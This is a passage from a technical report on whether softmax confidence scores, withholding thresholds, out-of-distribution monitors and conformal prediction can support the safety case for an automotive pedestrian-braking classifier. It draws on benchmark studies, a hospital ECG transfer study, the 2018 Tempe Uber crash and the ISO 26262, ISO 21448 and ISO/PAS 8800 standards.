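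Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which here is 0.153. If the three errors were ranked last, it would be 0.065, so the other 0.088 comes from poor ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC does not meet the requirements for a comprehensive measure, and proposes one that counts accepted errors as a share of all answers, including withheld ones. The mistake at 0.95 contributes 10% to that share at every threshold from 0.95 down to 0.80, whereas it contributes 25% or 14% to selective risk, depending on how many right answers are accepted with it.

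When the classifier withholds an answer, the car still has to act. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that the usual fallbacks are to hand control to the driver, which is hazardous when there is little time to react, and to make an emergency stop, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Withholding can therefore itself be dangerous, and a braking system whose classifier had 30% coverage would be of little use even if its selective risk were zero.

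### Temperature and ranking

With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the gap between the logits and T is the temperature. An image with a larger gap has higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling cannot change how images rank by confidence.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how softmax confidence ranks images. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with scores (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). Softmax confidence ranks the first image higher. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the scores and rescales them to add up to one, the confidences become 0.70 and 0.75, and the order reverses. Lowering the temperature gives the second-highest score more weight relative to the lower ones. Confidence therefore rises less for the first image, where one class has almost all of the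 remaining score, than for the second, where two classes split it almost evenly.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of images by softmax confidence unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for two classes. An engineer who refits the temperature of a classifier for pedestrians, animals and cones has to choose the withholding threshold and measure the selective risk again, because the system may now accept different images.

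### The softmax baseline

The standard evidence that softmax confidence ranks answers usefully comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They trained classifiers on three image datasets and compared the confidence of correct and incorrect answers. The AUROC for this comparison is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

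| Test pictures | Error rate | AUROC | Average confidence of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%, so the scores were misleading as probabilities, but they were good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Even an AUROC of 93% can overstate how well a detector works when errors are rare. Averaged over all detection rates, 43% of the flagged CIFAR-10 answers were wrong. That is much better than the 5% expected from random flagging, but by this measure more than half of the flagged answers were correct.

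Researchers in four separate fields later developed methods that they claimed did better than softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that each field used its own tests and that researchers had often not compared their methods with those from other fields. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets, both on familiar pictures and under several kinds of change. They used AURC, which also reflects a method's effect on the classifier's accuracy. No method beat the softmax baselines across all these tests.

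The table gives AURC as a percentage for some of the convolutional networks. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the score of the true class. Learned confidence adds an output to the classifier and trains it alongside the class prediction.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Wildlife cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.56% | 7.0% | 28.9% | 6.2% |
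| Softmax with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 6.7% | 26.9% | 5.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 7.3% | 29.0% | 14.3% |
| Learned confidence | 0.52% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 9.6% |

Both trained scores appear slightly better than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, but ConfidNet more than doubles the average risk on the wildlife pictures. The ConfidNet paper reported a better AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it left fewer errors to detect and had the lower AURC on both CIFAR datasets.

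Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make such a threshold less effective. A computer stores each score with limited precision, so a confidence very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the top logit leads the others by about 17. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when their scores have all rounded to 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic, 85.9% in 32-bit and 69.3% in 16-bit. Computers in cars often use low precision to save time and power, so a threshold that worked well in the laboratory could fail there with the same network. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64 bits or applying a temperature first.

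### Errors and unfamiliar pictures

Many proposed monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs as a stand-in for errors, but a classifier can be wrong on familiar pictures and right on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe a residual network that was right on 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and still right on 80.4% after they doubled the brightness. Suppose the network receives 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 brightened ones, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts its answers on the ordinary pictures and withholds the rest. The detector stops 1,960 errors but also withholds 8,040 right answers, and it lets through all 630 errors on the ordinary pictures.

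Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors, which flag every unfamiliar picture and no familiar ones, for 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new classes, so that every answer on them was wrong, the median detector missed more than 7% of all errors. It missed a larger share when the pictures were altered or under attack. The missed errors were all on familiar pictures, so a better detector of unfamiliar ones could not have caught them. The shares depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures in the test, and a car that is mostly driven through familiar scenes would make a larger proportion of its errors on them.

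"Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (the conditions the car is meant to handle), while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. A detector that compares pictures with the training data could flag both signs, but they call for different responses because the car is supposed to cope with the European one.

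#### The energy score

Softmax divides out the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the energy score puts that sum to use. It is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)),

and a detector flags pictures with high energy as unfamiliar. The logits 5, 2, 0 and 0, −3, −5 give identical softmax scores, but their energies are −5.05 and −0.05, so an energy threshold can separate them.

The energy score is poorly suited to finding ambiguous pictures. If pedestrian and cone both have a logit of 5 and animal has 0, the energy is −5.70. The detector would rate this picture as more familiar than the clear pedestrian at −5.05, although the softmax confidence is only 0.50. Both results can be right, because a blurred shape at dusk may be a familiar kind of picture that the classifier is still likely to get wrong.

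#### Distance between features

The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's features instead of its logits. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class, with a separate mean μ_k for each and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. For a new picture with features h, it computes

D² = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

for each class and takes the smallest value. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), its first feature has a standard deviation of 2, its second has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A picture at (2, 0) is then at distance 1 and a picture at (0, 2) is at distance 4, although both are equally far from the mean on paper.

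Jaeger and colleagues tested this detector on a vision transformer. In the rows with new classes, they mixed pictures of familiar classes with pictures of other things and left out the classifier's errors on the familiar classes. The figures are again AURC as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Test pictures for the CIFAR-100 classifier | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
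| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance did better than softmax confidence on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Its worst result was on unseen varieties of known classes, where its average risk was more than twice that of softmax confidence. An example of such a variety, for a pedestrian classifier, is a person in a costume that appeared in no training picture. The costume moves the features away from the mean whether or not the classifier recognises the person.

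### Combining a distance with softmax

Adding the distance to softmax confidence made error detection worse in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), even though the two scores use different information. The study used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a simpler distance, from a picture's features to the average features of its predicted class. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 92.3% for detecting errors, and the distance had 82.2%. A logistic regression that combined both with the entropy of the softmax scores (how evenly they are spread) reached only 88.1%. The study covers one training run, and the regression had only 76 errors to learn from.

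In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) obtained the opposite result with a more careful combination. They suggest that failures like this one occur because an ordinary distance mostly measures how clearly the features belong to a class, which softmax already reflects. When they measured distance to training pictures of the predicted class instead of to all training pictures, the AUROC of the distance alone rose by up to 5.6 points, but the gain was only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with softmax.

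Their method therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far a picture lies from its 100th nearest neighbour in the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles and combines them using one weight chosen on clean pictures. The combined score matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed pictures. The gains were small where softmax already ranked well. Two versions of the same vision transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the version with the weaker softmax ranking gained more.

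This is the best evidence so far that a method can improve on softmax without often making results worse, though it comes from the method's inventors. The method needs the network's internal features and a stored set of training examples, so a company that buys a classifier and receives only its scores could not use it.

### Monitors in a working system

A run-time monitor checks a classifier's inputs, internal features or outputs while the system is in use and rejects the outputs it flags. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues found that detectors based on output scores, including energy, had shown promise at detecting new classes, changed conditions and attacks, but seemed to do worse at detecting the classifier's errors. They also warn that tests differ and results conflict too much to conclude firmly which detector works best. Their finding about errors agrees with the experiments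 of Jaeger and colleagues. It isn't fully independent of the experiments of Guérin and colleagues, because several people worked on both the survey and that study. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction between unfamiliar inputs and model errors to aircraft that land using a camera.

Other monitors don't use confidence at all. One kind checks successive video frames and raises an alarm if an object repeatedly disappears and reappears. Another compares the camera's output with that of a laser scanner or a second camera. These can expose a confident mistake, but Ferreira and colleagues note that simple sensors can't adequately check a purely semantic judgement. A laser can confirm that something is on the road, but it can't reliably tell a pedestrian from another moving object. The car's radar has the same limit, so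 it can't correct a classifier that has labelled a pedestrian as a cone.

#### Safety-related measures

Whether withholding helps depends on how many errors remain and how often the system still gives right answers. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues measure both in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. The remaining error rate is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence above the threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it gets right with a confidence above the threshold. In the example of ten pictures, a threshold of 0.80 gives a remaining error rate of 10% and a remaining accuracy rate of 60%, and the system withholds the other 30%.

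The experiments compared softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential deep learning on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Ensembles gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers. On CIFAR-10, accepted wrong answers could fall from almost 12% to 2% of all inputs if the designers were willing to keep correct answers for only 75%. The system would then withhold its answers for the other 23%, and about 1 in 39 of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

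In Henne and colleagues' experiments, learned confidence came a strong second on CIFAR-10, which fits its good result on the same images in Jaeger and colleagues' study. The results on that study's other data sets are a reason not to generalise from CIFAR-10. Henne and colleagues also ran learned confidence on a larger network than the other methods, so its ranking may partly reflect the size of the network.

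Softmax did surprisingly well on traffic signs, although the other methods could reach lower remaining errors. Part of that difference may come from the thresholds, which rose in steps of 0.005 and therefore stopped at 0.995. An overconfident softmax network can give many answers with confidence above 0.995, and smaller steps might separate some of the errors among them. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, softmax was worse calibrated and less useful for reducing the remaining error, so the good result on signs may depend on the small six-layer network.

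The two rates are closer to what a safety engineer needs than a calibration error, but they weight all errors equally. A cone confidently labelled as an animal adds as much to the remaining error rate as a pedestrian confidently labelled as a cone. For the emergency brake, engineers would have to count missed pedestrians and false alarms separately.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cone", instead of a single answer. It guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen average rate, such as 80%. The split version keeps calibration pictures separate from training pictures.

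1. Set aside n labelled pictures that played no part in training. Here n is 9.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the softmax score of its true class. Suppose the results, in order, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.8, round up, and take the value at that position. This gives the eighth value, 0.60.
4. For a new picture, include every class for which 1 minus the softmax score is at most 0.60, which means every class with a score of at least 0.40.

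An image with scores of 0.95 for pedestrian, 0.05 for animal and 0.01 for cone gets the set {pedestrian}. One with 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.07 for animal and 0.45 for cone gets {pedestrian, cone}. If the scores are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, the set is empty, and the system can treat the answer as withheld.

The proof is a counting argument. It assumes that the nine calibration pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new picture's value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set contains the true class exactly when that value is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 8/10. Ties can only raise this probability. The softmax scores don't need to be calibrated, but poor scores lead to large sets that give the car very little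 information.

Higher targets need more calibration pictures. With nine pictures, a 95% target would require the tenth value in a list of nine, so the set has to include every class. A 99% target needs at least 99 pictures, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

#### What the guarantee covers

For a target of 1 − α, the guarantee is

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers the random choice of both the calibration pictures and the new picture. It doesn't hold separately for each calibration set. With nine independent calibration pictures and no ties, the long-run rate for one particular set of nine varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 pictures, the standard deviation is 1.3 points.

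The guarantee also does not hold for a particular image or class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show pedestrians and the target is 90%. The sets could contain the true class for 855 of the 900 other images but only 45 of the 100 pedestrian images. This would meet the target exactly, even though the sets would omit the true class for 55 pedestrian images.

Engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on pictures of pedestrians. To leave out at most 7% of pedestrians on average, the limit in SMIRK's requirements, they could take 99 such pictures and set the threshold at the 93rd value. That average covers all pedestrians, so the classifier could still leave out more than 7% of those pictured at night.

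A car that acts only when the prediction set contains a single class also loses the guarantee for the cases in which it acts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain two or three classes and always include the true one, and the other 600 contain one class each. If 90% of all sets contain the true class, the 100 that miss it are all single-class sets, so the car has the right answer in only 500 of the 600 cases in which it acts, or 83%.

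Finally, the guarantee fails when the new pictures are not exchangeable with the calibration pictures. For example, if sets contain the true class for 95% of day pictures and 45% of night pictures, they contain it for 90% of all pictures when one in ten is taken at night. In winter, when half the pictures may be taken at night, that rate falls to 70%. Calibrating on successive frames from one drive also breaks the assumption, because those frames resemble one another more than they resemble frames from later drives.

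#### A bound on accepted errors

A system that withholds answers needs a bound on the error rate among the answers it accepts. Gogulapati used risk control, a method related to conformal prediction, to compute such a bound for the CIFAR-10 classifier. He fixed 315 rules in advance, one for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. For each rule, he computed an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of errors among the accepted calibration pictures. He made each bound strict enough that all 315 would hold together with 95% confidence. He then chose the rule that accepted the most calibration pictures among those with a bound of at most 5%.

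Entropy was the best score with 1,000 calibration pictures. On the 10,000 test pictures, the rule using entropy accepted 84.8% of the answers, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The classifier had made 708 errors, of which the rule withheld about 534 and accepted 174. It also withheld about 984 correct answers.

The strict bounds make the target hard to meet with a small calibration set. Each rule may fail with a probability of only 0.05/315, or 0.00016. Even with no errors, a rule must accept 171 pictures before the bound falls below 5%, because 0.95^171 is about 0.00016. With only 250 calibration pictures, neither the feature distance nor its combination with softmax and entropy could meet the target.

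The guarantee limits the error rate across a single population of images. It assumes that calibration images and future images are drawn independently from that population, and that nobody adjusts the network, the scores or the list of thresholds after looking at the calibration labels. Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not apply to individual images, to a particular test sample or to arbitrary changes in the images. His experiments used only clean images.

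### What each method needs in advance

Each of these methods relies on advance knowledge of the inputs it has to catch.

| Method | What engineers need in advance | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on softmax confidence | Labelled pictures from the conditions of use | Confident errors |
| Energy or feature distance | Good reason to expect that dangerous pictures have unusual logits or features | Errors on pictures that look ordinary to the network |
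| Consistency checks or a second sensor | A rule that right outputs obey and wrong ones break | Errors that persist across frames or affect both sensors |
| Conformal prediction and risk control | Labelled pictures that are exchangeable with those in use, for every group that needs its own guarantee | Failures in groups that the calibration averages over, and in new conditions |

Engineers can set an out-of-distribution detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures without having any unfamiliar ones, but this fixes only how often the system withholds familiar pictures. To learn how often it would catch an unfamiliar object such as a mattress, they need pictures of mattresses or of objects that affect the network in the same way. They also need labelled pictures of pedestrians in the conditions where the car will drive, to learn how many pedestrians the system would miss.

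## Evidence from road data, clinics and an accident investigation

Most of the pictures in the experiments so far came from general collections with few road scenes. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) used road recordings, which are closer to the data an emergency brake would process. They trained Inception V3, a convolutional network with a softmax, to classify objects as pedestrians, cars or cyclists, then tested it on objects from other classes, such as vans and trams. Its average confidence on these was at least 0.97, higher than on its mistakes with the three familiar classes.

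The recordings came from two public collections, KITTI and Lyft Level 5. Separate networks classified camera images and depth images computed from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers cut each object out of the scene, so the networks only had to classify it, not find it. The KITTI test set contained 8,620 cars, 1,346 pedestrians and 488 cyclists.

On KITTI camera images, the network's average confidence was 0.85 when it misclassified objects from classes it had been trained on, and 0.98 when it labeled objects from classes it had not. On Lyft camera images, the averages were 0.94 and 0.996. A confidence threshold would therefore probably catch a larger share of the mistakes on trained classes than of the objects from untrained classes.

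These figures overstate the danger for a braking system, because 4,519 of the 4,786 KITTI objects from untrained classes were vans, trucks or trams, and calling a van a "car" does little harm. Another 222 were seated people, for whom "pedestrian" is a sensible answer, and 45 were things like trees and lampposts. Melotti and colleagues give only one average score for all of them, 0.983. Even if every van, truck and tram had scored 1, the other 267 objects must have averaged at least about 0.7.

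All four networks were also overconfident on familiar classes, since the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.31 to 2.46. Temperature scaling would have done little to lower their confidence on untrained classes. For an object with scores of 0.996, 0.002 and 0.002, the highest of those temperatures lowers the confidence only to 0.86. In an earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Object Classification using CNN ML-MAP layers*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2020) argued that the scaled scores were still overconfident because they remained close to 0 and 1. That doesn't follow, because a network that is nearly always right on familiar objects should give most of them scores close to 1.

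### A replacement for the softmax

Melotti and colleagues propose a replacement for softmax that needs no retraining. For each class, they build a histogram of the logits that the network produced for that class during training. For a new object, the new layer takes the height of the bar where each class's logit falls in that class's histogram. It adds 0.01 to each height and divides by the total, so the scores sum to one. They call this the maximum likelihood (ML) layer. A second version, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) layer, first multiplies each height by the height of a bell curve fitted to the same training logits.

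Suppose the logit for "car" is common, with a bar height of 0.20, and the heights for the other two classes are zero. The ML scores are then 0.91, 0.04 and 0.04. If the "car" logit is instead unusual, with a bar height of 0.002, the scores are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. A logit larger than any in training has a height of zero, so an extreme logit no longer produces extreme confidence.

| Data and sensor | Softmax, wrong answers | Softmax, untrained classes | MAP, wrong answers | MAP, untrained classes |
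| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, camera | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| KITTI, lidar | 0.874 | 0.970 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
| Lyft, camera | 0.939 | 0.996 | 0.383 | 0.375 |
| Lyft, lidar | 0.914 | 0.996 | 0.398 | 0.374 |

The ML layer had a smaller effect, lowering the average score for untrained classes to 0.708 on KITTI camera images. The F-score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed objects and false alarms, fell by at most about one percentage point.

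The MAP averages are close to one third, the lowest confidence possible with three classes. However, Melotti and colleagues show the scores of correct answers only in graphs, without an average. A layer that lowered every score would produce the same four columns, so the averages can't show whether right and wrong answers became easier to separate. Both layers reportedly had lower calibration errors than the raw softmax, but neither layer nor temperature scaling was best on both the ECE and the maximum calibration error.

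The layers' Bayesian names are also misleading. Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the same set of logits under each class. These layers compare three different logits, each with its own histogram, so their outputs add up to one but are not true posterior probabilities. In the example, the emergency brake would stop the vehicle for the unusual object, as it would with any nearly even split over three classes.

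### Objects that receive no score

No one crops the objects for a car's detector, so it has to propose a box around each one before it can score the contents. An object without a box has no score to calibrate. Suppose a road scene contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector draws 80 boxes labelled "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.90 each. If 72 boxes are right, the calibration is perfect, but the calculation leaves out the 28 pedestrians the detector missed. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that a detector gives no explicit uncertainty for the areas outside its boxes, so a route planner may wrongly take "no object" to mean that the road is clear.

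Missed objects seem to be the main problem when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector was trained on one set of road images and tested on another. Most of its errors were missed objects. The paper also describes a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with artificial fog. Recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate.

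The scores detectors produce can also be poorly calibrated. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.438 in clear weather and 0.579 at night. Its ECE stayed above 0.53 in every kind of bad weather tested, while lightweight detectors that find and name objects in a single step were more consistent. Even the clear-weather error is very large, and some of it may depend on which boxes the test counted. Kuzucu and colleagues found that common test procedures measure calibration on one set of boxes and accuracy on another.

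The direction of the calibration error isn't predictable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, reports that in new conditions detectors may become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with an object's class and size, so a single temperature can't correct it.

### A classifier at another hospital

Medicine offers a cleaner test because researchers can freeze a classifier and try it on patients from another hospital whose diagnoses doctors have already recorded. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, published in 2026, did this with recordings of the heart's electrical activity. These are signals rather than images, and a recording can have several diagnoses, so the scores need not add up to one. The question is still whether the scores match the observed frequencies at another hospital.

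The researchers developed the model on PTB-XL, a large public collection, and applied it unchanged to recordings from Ningbo in China. Averaged over the diagnoses, the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.210 (95% confidence interval 0.207 to 0.212), and the Brier score worsened from 0.121 to 0.174. The errors were largest for heart attack and thickened heart muscle, the two rarest diagnoses in Ningbo. There, the model's predictions of heart attack were correct 18% of the time, and its predictions of thickened heart muscle were correct 14% of the time.

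The model's ranking of patients held up better than its probabilities did. The researchers conclude that the model might help rank old recordings for review, but that using it for decisions would require local recalibration, new thresholds and a trial on new patients.

A difference in disease prevalence can cause such a failure even if the recordings look the same. Suppose a score of 0.50 is correct at a hospital where a quarter of the patients have the disease. At a hospital where only 5% have it, the same score implies a probability of about 0.14, because the odds before the test are about one-sixth as high. The low prevalence of the two worst diagnoses fits this explanation, but Ningbo's recordings may have differed in other ways too.

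For medical images, the best evidence remains the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, which included mammograms from a different scanner. Developers often test only on their own data. *NephroNet*, a classifier for kidney scans, has a fitted temperature of 1.42, but all its images came from Dhaka, and its developers acknowledge that they have not validated it at other institutions with different scanners. A hospital elsewhere would have no basis for using that temperature. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, recommends reassessing uncertainty on outside data and warns against assuming that one threshold will suit every setting.

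### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which was still under development. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's records that it had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

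| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
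| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned according to its label. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It could not work out speed or direction from a single position, so after most changes it treated her as a stationary obstacle beside the car's path, although she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, not into the car's path.

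A correct label alone might not have enabled the system to predict that the pedestrian would cross the road. The designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training covered it. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

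The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, the system's latest prediction was of a bicycle travelling along the left lane. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a pause to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms. Even without the pause, 1.2 seconds of braking would have taken only about 8 mph off a speed of 43 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up.

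Failures outside the classifier mattered too. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the collision with that brake active, assuming ideal sensors and using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

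#### Why this is not evidence about softmax scores

The record shows that the system's classifications were unstable and poorly used, but it does not by itself demonstrate softmax miscalibration. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which describes the system in more detail, lists labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, and it does not state that the classifier ended in a softmax. The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, and the timeline attributes the first label to radar and all later ones to lidar. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

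A well-calibrated classifier can still change its labels. Suppose the system scored her 0.45 for vehicle, 0.43 for other and 0.12 for bicycle, and a moment later the first two scores swapped. The label would change although the scores had hardly moved, and both sets of scores would correctly indicate uncertainty. If the system had instead given "vehicle" 0.99 and then "other" 0.99, at least one of those labels would have been wrong despite its high score. The published timeline would look the same in both cases.

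The two cases need different fixes. In the first, the planner could have used the uncertainty shown in the scores, for instance by allowing for several kinds of movement at once. In the second, the scores would not have shown the uncertainty, so the planner would have needed another warning, such as the switching between labels.

Uber's main repairs did not depend on confidence. The revised system keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and brakes in an emergency without the one-second pause. Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because that version contained other changes as well, the result can't show which repair made the difference.

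### What crash records leave out

Publishing the scores from crashes would help investigators explain each crash, but it would not show whether the scores are calibrated. Suppose an agency released the scores from 20 crashes, and in each one the car had given a wrong label a confidence of 0.95. If the fleet had given 400 answers with that confidence and the other 380 were right, those scores would be perfectly calibrated. If it had given only 40 and the other 20 were right, half the answers would be wrong and the scores would be far too high. Distinguishing these cases requires data on the answers that did not lead to crashes.

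Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. Those journeys would have been far better evidence than the crash, provided the company had kept each object's confidence scores and later established what the object was. The NTSB reports that the fleet had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated driving, and that another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. Those figures don't show how often the system mislabelled a pedestrian who had left the road before the car arrived.

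Without published scores and outcomes, outsiders can't tell whether an operator's confidence scores are calibrated, or whether they are calibrated by day but not at night. They also can't check whether a recalibration that worked on test pictures still works on the road. A low crash rate doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, because an attentive human operator, a second sensor or an empty road may have prevented crashes despite bad scores.

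Even a complete log of the detector's scores would omit the people it never detected. To count them, an operator would need a separate source, such as later frames, another sensor or a human review of randomly sampled video. The log would also have to record the software version that produced each score, because Uber's system changed substantially between March and September 2018.

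## What a safety argument can rest on confidence scores

A manufacturer has to decide whether its emergency brake is safe enough before the brake has any record on the road. It presents its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the brake adds no unreasonable risk in town traffic by day. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones, such as "the classifier misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres", until a test or an analysis can support each one.

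Confidence scores can enter a safety case in three ways. Before release, engineers can use them to sort test results and state an error rate for, say, all pictures with a pedestrian score below 0.05. In the moving car, a low confidence score can trigger a fallback. The car can also pass the score to software that combines data from several sensors or plans a path. Each use depends on a different claim about the score, and good evidence for one claim may be worthless for another.

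### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed memory chip or a software bug. Evidence under ISO 26262 can show that the car's computer calculates the softmax as intended, but it does not cover a network that runs without faults but gives a child a pedestrian score of 0.02. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, add that ISO 26262 recognises arguments from a record of successful use, but does not specify how to build one for a learned component whose performance depends on its surroundings.

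ISO 21448 covers cases like the child with the score of 0.02. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but not well enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. In the standard's terms, the network has an "insufficiency", and a "triggering condition", such as low sun behind the child, exposes it. The manufacturer has to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions. Engineers can then derive a performance target for each part of the system, such as a limit on false detections. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't state what holds in another.

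ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. According to Patel and Jung, if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the developers of the larger system. A confidence score that is accurate by day but not at night would be an example. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists nearly identical video frames, one in the training data and the next in the test data, as an example of a lack of independence between the two datasets.

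None of the requirements that these papers describe sets a limit on calibration error, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the acceptable risk and defend it. Willers and colleagues noted in 2020 that engineers often can't calculate such thresholds, and that it was still an open question when a safety concern is sufficiently reduced.

### Doubt about the evidence and doubt about the argument

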